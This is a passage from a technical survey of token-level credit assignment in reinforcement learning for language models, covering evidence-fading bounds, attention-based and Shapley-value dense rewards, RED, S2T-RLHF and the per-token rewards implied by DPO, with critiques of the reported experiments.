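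Using estimated advantages adds an error of up to $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the estimates' mean squared error on the data used to check them. $C$ measures how much more often some policy could take a step than that step appears in those data. Estimates that are accurate on current responses may therefore be inaccurate on responses that become common later in training.

### How evidence about an early step fades

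Emadi models a process as a chain of abstract states. For reasoning, the state is the meaning of the text so far, so two wordings of the same equation count as one state. Later steps make it harder to tell from the final score whether step $t$ was sound or contained an error, because the policy may recover from an error or make a new one after a sound step.

The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Emadi assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta<1$ of it. If the divergence is $\Delta^2$ just after step $t$, it is at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ in the final outcomes. Telling the two cases apart therefore takes at least

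$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, where $\epsilon$ is the sum of the two error probabilities. Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which $n$ outcomes could be enough. With $\Delta^2=0.1$, a million outcomes reach back about 110 steps at $\eta=0.9$ and 32 steps at $\eta=0.7$. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps even at $\eta=0.9$.

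Suppose that reasoning is either on track or off track, has a 5% chance of switching at each step, and succeeds if it ends on track. This gives $\eta=0.81$. With 20 steps left, the chance of success is 56% if the reasoning is on track and 44% if it is off track. With 100 steps left, the two chances differ by less than 0.003 percentage points.

Intermediate inspections, in which a person, a program or a process reward model judges the current state, help because the evidence has to last only until the next inspection. If $\eta$ is the same throughout, even spacing is best because it minimizes the longest gap. At $\eta=0.7$, $\Delta^2=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, judging a step 100 steps before the end takes at least 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> samples. Three evenly spaced inspections reduce the longest gap to 25 steps and the minimum to about 60,000. Inspections should be closer together around steps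 that blur the evidence more. The number of inspections must grow almost in proportion to the length to keep the number of samples polynomial.

However, adding up the results of these inspections as rewards would change the training goal. Emadi points out that a policy with 99% accuracy at each of 100 steps would average 99 points out of 100. If errors are independent, only 37% of its responses would contain no errors.

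Emadi also argues that sampling more responses to the same prompt helps only a little, because correlated outcomes contain less information than independent ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, he measured a correlation of about 0.49, which meant that 16 samples contained only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. But independent samples from a fixed model are uncorrelated once the prompt is given. The measured correlation probably reflects some problems being easier than others, a difference that GRPO's group baseline removes.

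Emadi tested the fading of evidence only on simulated chains with a known $\eta$. For real text, $\eta$ depends on how one groups responses by meaning. If every distinct text is its own state, different responses never merge, so $\eta$ is 1 and the bound implies no fading.

### Why both results can be true

Emadi says his setting falls outside the one Jia and colleagues study because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially when every step may fail. If the data policy makes a fatal error at 10% of steps, a flawless policy is about 38,000 times as likely as the data policy to still be on track after 100 steps. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence also fades exponentially in the on-track/off-track example, where the data policy spends about half its time in each state and coverage is therefore good.

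The two papers also have different goals. Jia and colleagues want a policy whose expected score is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was sound, however little it affects the score. In his model, a step that is hard to judge from pass/fail outcomes also has little effect on the success rate, at most $\tfrac12\eta^{(H-t)/2}\Delta$. If Jia and colleagues set their tolerance that low, their bound would also require exponentially many samples. The results are compatible, and an early step that is hard to judge may matter little to the current policy's score.

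The 5% switching rate describes only one policy. Later in training, as the policy gets better at staying on track, the same early choice may have a larger effect on the outcome.

Emadi's lower bound also assumes that the learner uses only final outcomes, although a learner can read the steps in between. If it can recognize the abstract states, it can first learn which late states tend to lead to success, then judge earlier steps by the states they lead to. In the on-track/off-track example, the learner then doesn't need exponentially many samples, because it can estimate the switching rate directly. A critic is meant to do the same for text, but it has to learn which differences in wording matter.

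Emadi suggests that fading evidence explains why critics often give nearly constant predictions for the early steps of long reasoning chains. Such predictions are right if the true values are nearly equal. But a badly trained critic can give them too, so we can't tell from the predictions alone which explanation is correct.

### Credit compared with what?

A token has no credit by itself. One must name an alternative token and a rule for finishing the response after each. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the credit of a token or longer unit $a$ as the expected difference in score between it and an alternative. Written with Q-values, that is

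$$\mathrm{credit}(a)=Q_\rho(z,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q}\big[Q_\rho(z,a')\big]$$

The policy chose $a$, while $a'$ is an alternative drawn from $q$. Both branches start from the same state $z$, and the rules $\rho$ determine how each branch continues and is scored. The advantage is the special case in which the current policy both generates the alternative and finishes the response.

Suppose a policy chooses token A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10%, and its responses succeed 70% of the time after A, 80% after B and 20% after C. Its average success rate is 73%, so A's advantage is −0.03. A's credit is +0.5 compared with C and −0.1 compared with B. If a stronger model finished the responses and succeeded 95% of the time after A and 85% after B, A's credit compared with B would be +0.1. All these figures are correct, and they differ because A's credit depends on what it is compared with and which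 model finishes the response.

Zhang proves that we can measure the credit for a choice if we can restore the state just before it. Running both alternatives from that state under the same rules and averaging the difference in score gives an unbiased estimate of the credit.

His other proposition shows that credit can be impossible to determine from the records when something outside the text affects the outcome. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded run succeeds. If action 1 would always have worked, while action 0 works only when the coin flip selects it, the credit of action 1 is +1/2. If the roles are reversed, it is −1/2. The records are identical in both cases, so even the sign of the credit can't be determined from any amount of such data.

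The restoration result applies to a single response with no hidden environment. If the model, tokenizer, sampling settings and scoring rule stay fixed, the prompt and the tokens so far are the whole state, and feeding them back to the model restores the choice. Zhang warns that this may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state during the original run, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure the resulting noise.

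Ordinary training samples also avoid the hidden-coin problem, because the model draws each token at random with probabilities that depend only on the text before it. But a long partial response usually occurs only once, with one continuation, so the records don't show how a different next token would have scored. Training must either average over many responses, as the policy gradient does, or generate a continuation with a different token at that point.

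### Constants, noise and compute

Jia and colleagues suggest that algorithmic limitations probably explain any practical advantage of step rewards, since the data requirements differ only polynomially. But a polynomial difference can be large. When only the total reward is seen, their bound requires $H^3$ times as many samples as a published bound for a similar algorithm with step rewards, which is 8,000 times as many for 20 steps and a billion times as many for 1,000 tokens. They suspect that this factor comes from their lemma and leave open whether a better proof could reduce it, so only experiments can show the real difference.

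The comparison also assumes that the step-reward learner receives exact rewards. Real step labels contain mistakes, and in Emadi's model a noisy inspection preserves less evidence than a perfect one.

Neither paper compares training methods at equal compute. Suppose a method samples eight endings after each of 20 steps to estimate the value at that point. The endings average about half the length of the response, so labeling one response takes about as many tokens as generating 80 more. To be the better use of that compute, the step labels would have to improve the policy more than those 80 responses and their final scores would.

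## How can a reward model's score be divided among the tokens?

Sampling several endings after every step takes a lot of compute. The reward model that has just scored the response can provide token-level credit with less compute. One can derive this credit from the values the model computes on the way to its score, or from how the score changes when the response is altered.

### Even shares and attention weights

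Splitting the score $R$ evenly, so that each of the $T$ tokens gets $R/T$, takes almost no computation but adds no information about which tokens mattered.

Attention-based credit, the method that *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes, makes the shares unequal. Reward models are transformers. In each attention layer, a transformer updates its representation of a position by taking a weighted average of information from the text up to that position, with positive weights that add up to 1. The reward model reads its score off the final position, so the method takes the last layer's weights at that position. It averages them over the attention heads (units that compute separate sets of weights in parallel) and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. Token $t$ then gets

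$$r_t=m\,\alpha_t R+(1-m)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the token's weight and $m$ sets how much of the score follows the weights instead of staying on the last token. The weights come from the same pass through the network that produces the score, so the method needs almost no extra compute. It assumes that a token's weight in the last layer measures its contribution to the score.

The paper tested the method with PPO on three tasks. GPT-2 continued film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarized Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA answered single requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Within a task, the total reward, the KL target and the PPO settings were the same for every method. The table gives the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

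| Task | Terminal reward | Even smoothing | Attention-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, attention-based credit reached the best level of the terminal-reward runs in fewer than half as many steps. It also got a higher reward at almost every distance from the reference policy, so its gain didn't come simply from drifting further. On summaries, the intervals overlap. On dialogue, the model trained with attention-based credit won 69% of comparisons with the terminal-reward model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. The table can't separate how fast a method learns from the level it finally reaches, because an average over training depends on both.

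The paper also tried the policy's attention weights in place of the reward model's. On film reviews, the policy's weights did slightly better than even smoothing and about as well as the terminal reward. The reward model's attention therefore seems to carry some information about the score on film reviews, beyond how much some words matter more than others in any text.

### Why does even smoothing help at all?

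On dialogue, spreading the score evenly across the tokens achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, or about 86%. A second experiment in *Dense Reward for Free* suggests why. The researchers forced GPT-2's film reviews into four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With a terminal reward, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and runs often reached a good policy and then lost it. The runs that succeeded did about as well as those with short reviews. Training stayed stable with every version of per-token rewards, including the even split. The researchers didn't search widely for better PPO settings, so other settings might have stabilized the terminal-reward runs.

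I think the explanation lies mostly in how PPO passes a reward back through the response. Suppose a response has 150 tokens, the critic is untrained and predicts zero everywhere, and GAE uses the common default of $\lambda=0.95$. With a terminal reward, the first token's advantage is $0.95^{149}$ of the score, or about 0.0005. With even smoothing, it is

$$\frac{R}{150}\left(1+0.95+0.95^2+\cdots+0.95^{149}\right)\approx0.13\,R$$

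which is nearly 280 times as large. A trained critic would close most of this gap, but even smoothing gives the early tokens a signal before the critic has learned anything. Training at $\lambda=1$ would be a direct test, since the first token would then be credited with the whole score under both schemes.

The paper shows that the critic's loss is much lower with attention-based credit, and argues that a more accurate critic leads to better policy updates. But the loss can fall without any gain in accuracy, because the remaining reward the critic has to predict is smaller. If the score $R$ is split evenly among $T$ tokens, the reward-to-go shrinks steadily from $R$ to $R/T$, and its mean square over a long response is about $R^2/3$. A critic with the same percentage error at every token would then have about a third of the loss it would have if the whole score came at the last token.

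Shorter responses need less of this help, which is consistent with the film-review result, where spreading the score evenly across tokens did worse than giving it all at the end. Response length doesn't explain why summaries showed no gain.

### Scoring the response as it grows

*RED*, which some papers cite under the earlier title *R3HF*, rewards each token for the change it makes in the reward model's score:

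$$r_t=R_\phi(x,y_{\le t})-R_\phi(x,y_{<t})$$

Here $R_\phi(x,y_{\le t})$ is the score of the prompt $x$ followed by the response up to token $t$. A single pass through the network is enough to get all the partial scores, because the network computes an internal state at every position from the text up to there, and the scoring layer can be applied to each state. In the paper's example, a model's answer, "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse", scores 0.8. The largest reward goes to "Yes", and some other tokens get negative rewards.

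Each token can be rewarded by how much it changes the reward model's score. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for every response to it. The rewards would be true advantages if a partial response's score equaled its value, meaning the average final score the policy would reach from there. But a reward model rates a half-written response as if it were finished, so a sentence that breaks off before its main point may score badly even if the policy nearly always completes it well. Because the partial scores act as a potential, these errors give the critic a worse starting point but don't change which response is best.

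*RED* reports tests on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On questions from the Nectar dataset, the average reward rose from 1.46 with ordinary PPO to 3.48 with RED on LLaMA, from 3.97 to 5.63 on LLaMA 3, and from 4.16 to 4.50 on Qwen2.5. GPT-4 also compared each trained model with its starting point. On LLaMA, PPO won 33.5% of these comparisons and lost 31.5%, while RED won 59.5% and lost 20.5%. The newer models showed no such improvement, with the margin of wins over losses going from 12.5 percentage points with PPO to 13 with RED on LLaMA 3, and from 6.5 to 5 on Qwen2.5. On Reddit summaries, however, Qwen2.5's margin rose from 31 points to 44.

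The gain was much smaller with RLOO, which has no critic. On LLaMA, the reward rose from −0.08 to 0.25. The paper's explanation is that RLOO depends on the quality and variety of its samples. A simpler one is that RLOO's group baseline cancels RED's change to the total reward, as it does with any potential. Any remaining difference would have to come from crediting tokens separately or from chance.

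To test whether the division has to be accurate, the researchers added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward, so the total stayed the same. The noise was as large as the natural spread of the token rewards, and RED still beat the terminal reward. This is a mild test, because random noise averages out over many responses, while an error that always favored the same kind of token would not.

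### Averaging over every order

RED's reward for a sentence depends on its place in the response. A compliment may add less to the score after three others than it would at the start. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, remove this dependence with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Their method splits the response into $N$ segments and scores versions of it that contain only some of them, with blank space in place of the rest. A segment's credit is the average change in score when it joins, over every order in which the segments could be added:

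$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all segments, $S$ is a subset of $P$ that excludes segment $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for a response containing only the segments in $S$. The score of the empty response counts as zero.

An invented film review has three segments: A is "The acting is weak," B is "but the story is moving" and C is "and beautifully filmed." Alone, they score −2, 2 and 1. A and B together score 1, A and C score −1, B and C score 5, and the whole review scores 4.

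| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| B, A, C | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C, A | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| C, B, A | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 4, as do the averages. The top row takes the segments in the order they were written, so it shows the credit RED would give if the prompt alone scored zero. RED gives B and C equal credit, whereas the Shapley value gives B more because B raises the score substantially even when it comes early. The Shapley value also always gives equal credit to segments with identical effects and no credit to a segment that never changes the score. However, it makes an early segment's credit depend on later text, so training on rewards-to-go can be biased in the way described earlier.

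The example needs seven scores, one for each non-empty subset, but twenty segments would need more than a million. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximation called the Owen value, which sorts the segments into groups and adds or removes other groups only as whole blocks. The number of scores then grows with the square of $N$. They also use single tokens as segments for short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones and sentences for long ones. The policy gets each segment's credit at the segment's last token.

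On film reviews, summaries and dialogue, training with SCAR reached a higher reward than training with the terminal reward, a reward spread evenly over the tokens, or attention-based credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the SCAR model's summaries above those of the terminal-reward model 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo rated its dialogue responses higher 56.3% of the time. The compute SCAR needs depends heavily on how the text is segmented. In a comparison on summaries with one run of each method, SCAR with single tokens earned less reward per GPU hour than attention-based credit, while SCAR with phrases earned more than every baseline.

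### Sentences first, then tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) doubt that finer credit is always better. They argue that people judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, so a reward model's preferences have meaning at about the level of a sentence. Dividing the score more finely may amplify the reward model's noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then allows only limited differences between the tokens within each sentence.

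To measure a sentence's influence, the method makes up to three variants of it, each with one word deleted, and rescores the whole response with each one. It records the drop in score and the change in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression then finds a vector $v_i$ whose product with the change in embedding best predicts the drop. At most three observations can't determine a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, so the result depends heavily on the regression's penalty on long vectors.

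The sentences then "bargain" over the score. Let $M_{ij}=v_i\cdot v_j$ measure how far the influences of two sentences point the same way. The method looks for positive coefficients $b_i$ that satisfy

$$b_i\,(Mb)_i=1\quad\text{for every sentence }i$$

and gives sentence $i$ a share $\omega_i$ of the score proportional to $(Mb)_i$. If the vectors are all at right angles to each other, the solution is $b_i=1/\lVert v_i\rVert$, and each share is proportional to the length of the sentence's vector. Two sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 get 75% and 25%. The length shows how strongly the score reacts to a sentence, but not in which direction. In that case, a sentence that badly hurts a response can get the largest share of its positive score.

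Within a sentence, a small network gives each token a positive number, and the token's share is its number divided by the sentence's total. The network and the policy are trained together on the policy's loss. As Chen and colleagues write that loss, the network can lower it in a good response by moving weight to tokens that were already likely, which are not necessarily the decisive ones.

In practice, the method doesn't hand out these shares as rewards. It uses them to adjust the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

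$$A_t=A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of its sentence times the sentence's share of the response, $\bar w$ is the average of $w_t$, and $\lambda$ (again unrelated to the one in GAE) sets how much the tokens' advantages can differ. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and clipping keeps the ratio between 0 and 2, every token gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual advantage.

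Most of the extra computation goes into scoring the variants. A ten-sentence response needs up to 30 extra scores, fewer than the Shapley approximation may need for many short segments. The method may also miss important words because it normally deletes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Standard part-of-speech schemes class "not" as a particle, but Chen and colleagues list negations among the words that can reverse a meaning.

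The S2T-RLHF experiments used Gemma-2-9B as the policy, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons against the terminal reward and lost 36.5%. It won 51.5% and lost 38% against attention-based credit, and won about 48% and lost 43% against SCAR. The full version of S2T-RLHF also moved the policy furthest from the reference policy, so part of its advantage may come from letting the policy change more.

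The ablations only partly support the case for sentences. At aggressive learning rates, a version with only the token stage was less stable early in training than one with only the sentence stage. But with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the token-only version lost to the full method by about 7 points, while the sentence-only version lost by 19. With a larger reward model as the judge, the token-only version lost by about 9 points and the sentence-only version by about 5.

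### Can the reward model's internals and partial scores be trusted?

Attention weights show where a layer draws its information from, but they may reveal little about how that information changes the score. By the last layer, each position's representation includes information from the text before it, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the whole sentence. Cao and colleagues give an example in which attention-based credit puts much of a positive review's score on the final full stop and almost none on the words of praise. They add that earlier layers also shape the score. *Dense Reward for Free* treats the last layer as the most relevant, leaves the choice of heads and layers for further work, and notes that other ways of measuring a token's contribution would need much more computation.

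They also concede that attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If a response has a good half and a bad half, both are rewarded or both are penalized. They reply that such a response would score near zero, so its token rewards would be small. This assumes that zero means average quality, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the model gives average responses a 5, both halves would get large positive rewards. Subtracting a baseline corrects the overall level, but the two halves still get credit of the same sign. Spreading the score evenly across tokens has the same limitation, as does S2T-RLHF, while RED and SCAR can give negative credit.

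RED and SCAR instead depend on scores for text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In the thesis proposal *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025), one of SCAR's two lead researchers, criticizes methods that score partial responses for this and presents SCAR as a solution. But SCAR scores responses with blank gaps, which are hardly more natural than responses that stop early. Cao and colleagues list the assumption that such text can be scored meaningfully among SCAR's limitations, and point out that it fails for a program that checks only the final answer. They describe a better version, in which the policy would rewrite the missing segments and the method would average the resulting scores, but this would require generating new text for every subset of segments. Bad partial scores also do more harm in SCAR than in RED, because they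 determine the credit itself instead of acting as a potential. S2T-RLHF avoids much of the problem by deleting only one word at a time.

Attention-based credit also needs the policy and the reward model to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out many publicly available reward models. *Dense Reward for Free* calls for a way to convert rewards between tokenizers. RED has the same constraint because it reads a score at each of the reward model's tokens. SCAR could avoid this constraint when it assigns credit to phrases or sentences, since the reward model only has to score text.

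### Do the gains hold up in other experiments?

Attention-based credit has been independently tested the most, because later papers use it as a baseline. The table gives average reward after training, and scores are comparable only within a row. The first three rows are from Cao and colleagues, and Zhang's proposal has the complete figures. The other rows are from *RED*.

| Task and policy | Terminal reward | Even smoothing | Attention-based credit | The paper's own method |
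|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 (SCAR) |
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 (SCAR) |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 (SCAR) |
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | – | −0.43 | 3.48 (RED) |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 8B | 3.97 | – | 2.48 | 5.63 (RED) |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.22 | – | 0.15 | 0.22 (RED) |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 8B | 1.88 | – | 1.68 | 1.99 (RED) |

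Attention-based credit beat the terminal reward in only two of the seven comparisons. One of those was on film reviews, where its scores varied widely between runs (± 1.60). On summaries, Cao and colleagues had trouble reproducing results with the original code and switched to another implementation.

The dialogue row is the most informative because it uses the original code, policy and reward model. In that row, the terminal reward finished ahead of both attention-based credit and even smoothing. The original experiment averaged reward over training, while the rerun measured it on test prompts at the end, so both results could be right if dense rewards speed up early learning but lead to a worse final policy. That would fit the explanation based on the critic, in which dense rewards help less as the critic learns. The rerun's reported spread over five seeds is 0.01 or less, which seems very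 small for reinforcement learning.

The 69% preference on AlpacaEval looks doubtful too. In the rerun, SCAR's dialogue responses beat the terminal-reward model's 56.3% of the time and attention-based credit's 54.9% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, attention-based credit would beat the terminal reward only about 51% of the time. The same calculation for summaries gives about 51%, although attention-based credit had a much higher reward there.

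RED and SCAR have had fewer outside tests. Chen and colleagues compared their method, S2T-RLHF, with SCAR but not with RED, and they compared each baseline only with S2T-RLHF, not with the terminal reward. The newest policies in any of these experiments are LLaMA 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024, so the results are untested here on later models.

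## What per-token rewards does direct preference optimization imply?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so it has no separate reward model whose score could be divided among tokens. The trained policy still implies a reward for each token, which one can compute by comparing the token's probability under that policy with its probability under the reference policy.

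### From the loss to a reward for each token

DPO starts from the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which gives each response the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R/\beta}/Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. DPO puts the log-ratios in place of the scores and fits the policy to people's choices:

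$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability.

Each log-ratio in the loss is a sum of per-token terms, called implicit rewards:

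$$\hat r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The DPO gradient applies the same multiplier to every token of the preferred response and the negative of that multiplier to every token of the rejected one. Any differences between tokens therefore have to emerge over many pairs, much as they do in GRPO.

*From r to Q* works out what the implicit rewards mean once training has found the best policy. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the most that any policy can expect to earn from the partial response $s_t$ onward, after KL penalties. The best policy gives each candidate token the probability

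$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

so a token gains probability if its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to exceeds the value of the current state. Taking logarithms gives the main result:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage under the best policy. When the only reward is a final score, the advantage of each token before the last is the change in $V^*$ from adding that token.

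It is tempting to read this as the change in the chance of success, but that is only roughly right. On a pass/fail task where the reference policy would finish the response correctly with probability $p$, the formula for $V^*$ works out to

$$V^*=\beta\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)$$

The table applies this to the four-token response from the first section, taking its values as the reference policy's chances of success.

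| Token | Chance of success before and after | Change | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 → 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.011 |

The implicit rewards pick out the same tokens, but at $\beta=0.1$ they are much smaller. At that setting, the best policy succeeds almost every time even from a state where the reference policy fails half the time, so a good second token adds little. Fatal errors still get large negative rewards; the second token's implicit reward would have been −0.93 if it had made success impossible.

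### When does the result apply?

The equation for the best policy is informative only if training has come close to the best policy for people's actual preferences. *From r to Q* points out that any language model is the best policy for some reward. Implicit rewards computed from a badly trained model will therefore also satisfy the equation, but for a reward that doesn't match those preferences.

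The preference pairs must also cover the alternatives to each token. If no response in the data contains them, the network's extrapolation to them determines the token's implicit reward.

Even with perfect training, $V^*$ is the value function of the best policy, not of the policy being trained. Suppose a response makes an arithmetic slip that the best policy would notice and correct, but the current policy would carry through to a wrong answer. The implicit reward then penalizes the slip too lightly for training the current policy. Like the advantages of any policy other than the one being trained, implicit rewards are safe to add up over a response but not to use as multipliers in the gradient.

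A negative implicit reward does not prove that a token is bad. For tokens sampled from the reference policy, the average implicit reward is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO, and *From r to Q* shows that the implicit rewards of those responses should then fall during training. In the paper's experiment, these rewards did fall, while the gap between them and the rewards of the rejected responses grew.

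### Pairs fix the total and leave the parts open

Suppose people judge responses by adding up a private score for each sentence. Potential-based shaping of those scores wouldn't change which responses people prefer, so we couldn't distinguish the shaped scores from the original ones, however many comparisons we collected.

*From r to Q* proves that DPO can match the preferences produced by any per-token reward, but DPO always represents that reward as the advantages of the optimal policy. A sentence that people like for its own sake may get almost no implicit reward if the reference policy would nearly always have written it.

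In principle, this form is unique. If the data determined the score of every possible response, they would also determine each response's probability under the best policy, and therefore the probability of every token. A typical preference dataset has only one pair per prompt, far too few to determine all those scores. Moving 0.3 of implicit reward from one token of a response to another does not change the loss on that pair, so how DPO divides the reward among tokens depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts. If the two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, and the pair provides information only about what follows.

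### Is the division meaningful?

The evidence in favor comes from a few examples. In *From r to Q*, the researchers used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone who had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position in a correct summary, then colored each token by its implicit reward. The false words got low rewards, while the other tokens, including those between the two errors, kept about the same rewards as in the correct summary. In two other examples, an invented "busted knee" and a wrongly mentioned iPhone got low rewards.

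This is more than the training data contained, since people had only compared whole summaries. But the researchers call the observations qualitative and ask for larger studies. A simpler process could also have produced the same pictures. DPO may only have made the policy more confident, raising the probability of likely tokens and lowering that of unlikely ones. Any unlikely word would then get a low implicit reward, including "250k", which is unlikely in a summary of that post. A test with words that are unlikely but correct could distinguish the two explanations.

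The paper's other, less direct experiment used beam search. The paper's equations imply that searching for the most probable partial response under the best policy amounts to searching for the one with the highest reward so far plus value to come. On 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a beam search that kept five candidates at a time raised the DPO models' win rates by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which the paper describes as a sign of over-optimization. The probabilities of partial responses therefore seem to carry some, but limited, information about quality.

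### Feeding the rewards to PPO

*DPO Meets PPO* proposes reinforced token optimization (RTO), which runs PPO on token rewards taken from a DPO model. With a KL penalty on the policy in training, such a reward has the form

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

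where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the strengths of the reward and the penalty. If the DPO model were the best policy for the true score, its token rewards would add up to that score minus a constant for the prompt. PPO would then pursue the same goal as with a terminal reward, with the credit already divided.

However, if these are the only rewards and $\beta_1=\beta_2$, the terms for the reference policy cancel, and the policy with the highest expected reward after the penalty is the DPO model that PPO started from. If the penalty is half as strong as the reward, the best policy squares the factor by which DPO changed each response's probability, which exaggerates both what DPO learned correctly and its mistakes. Improving on a well-trained DPO model therefore requires more information, such as a separate reward model's score at the end of the response. The exaggeration alone may happen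 to improve an imperfect DPO model.

*T-REG* (2024) compared RTO with several token-level methods and with plain DPO. RTO was the strongest of the existing token-level methods and did as well as DPO or better, especially on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult requests. Measuring how much the dense reward contributed would require comparing RTO with PPO on a terminal reward, because RTO also differs from DPO in training on responses that the policy writes itself.

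### Token-level versions of DPO

Other methods change the DPO loss, and "token-level" in their names can mean different things. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), or TDPO, adds a term for the forward KL divergence at each position. This term compares the trained and reference policies' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while DPO's log-ratio involves only the token written. It controls how far the policy drifts at each token but doesn't estimate which tokens deserve credit. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) describes TDPO's aim as better control over alignment and diversity. In tests reported in *TGDPO* (2025), TDPO's results were very close to DPO's.

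TGDPO takes token rewards from an already trained model and uses them to guide a new round of DPO. The choice of that model matters a great deal. In one of the paper's settings, TGDPO with token rewards from a DPO model scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 11.0% and 11.7% for TDPO. With rewards from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adjusts for length, TGDPO scored 26.9% and 25.3%.

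T-REG has the model generate its own token rewards and adds a loss term that favors high-reward tokens. When the researchers replaced the self-generated rewards with token rewards derived from DPO, the results were about the same or worse.

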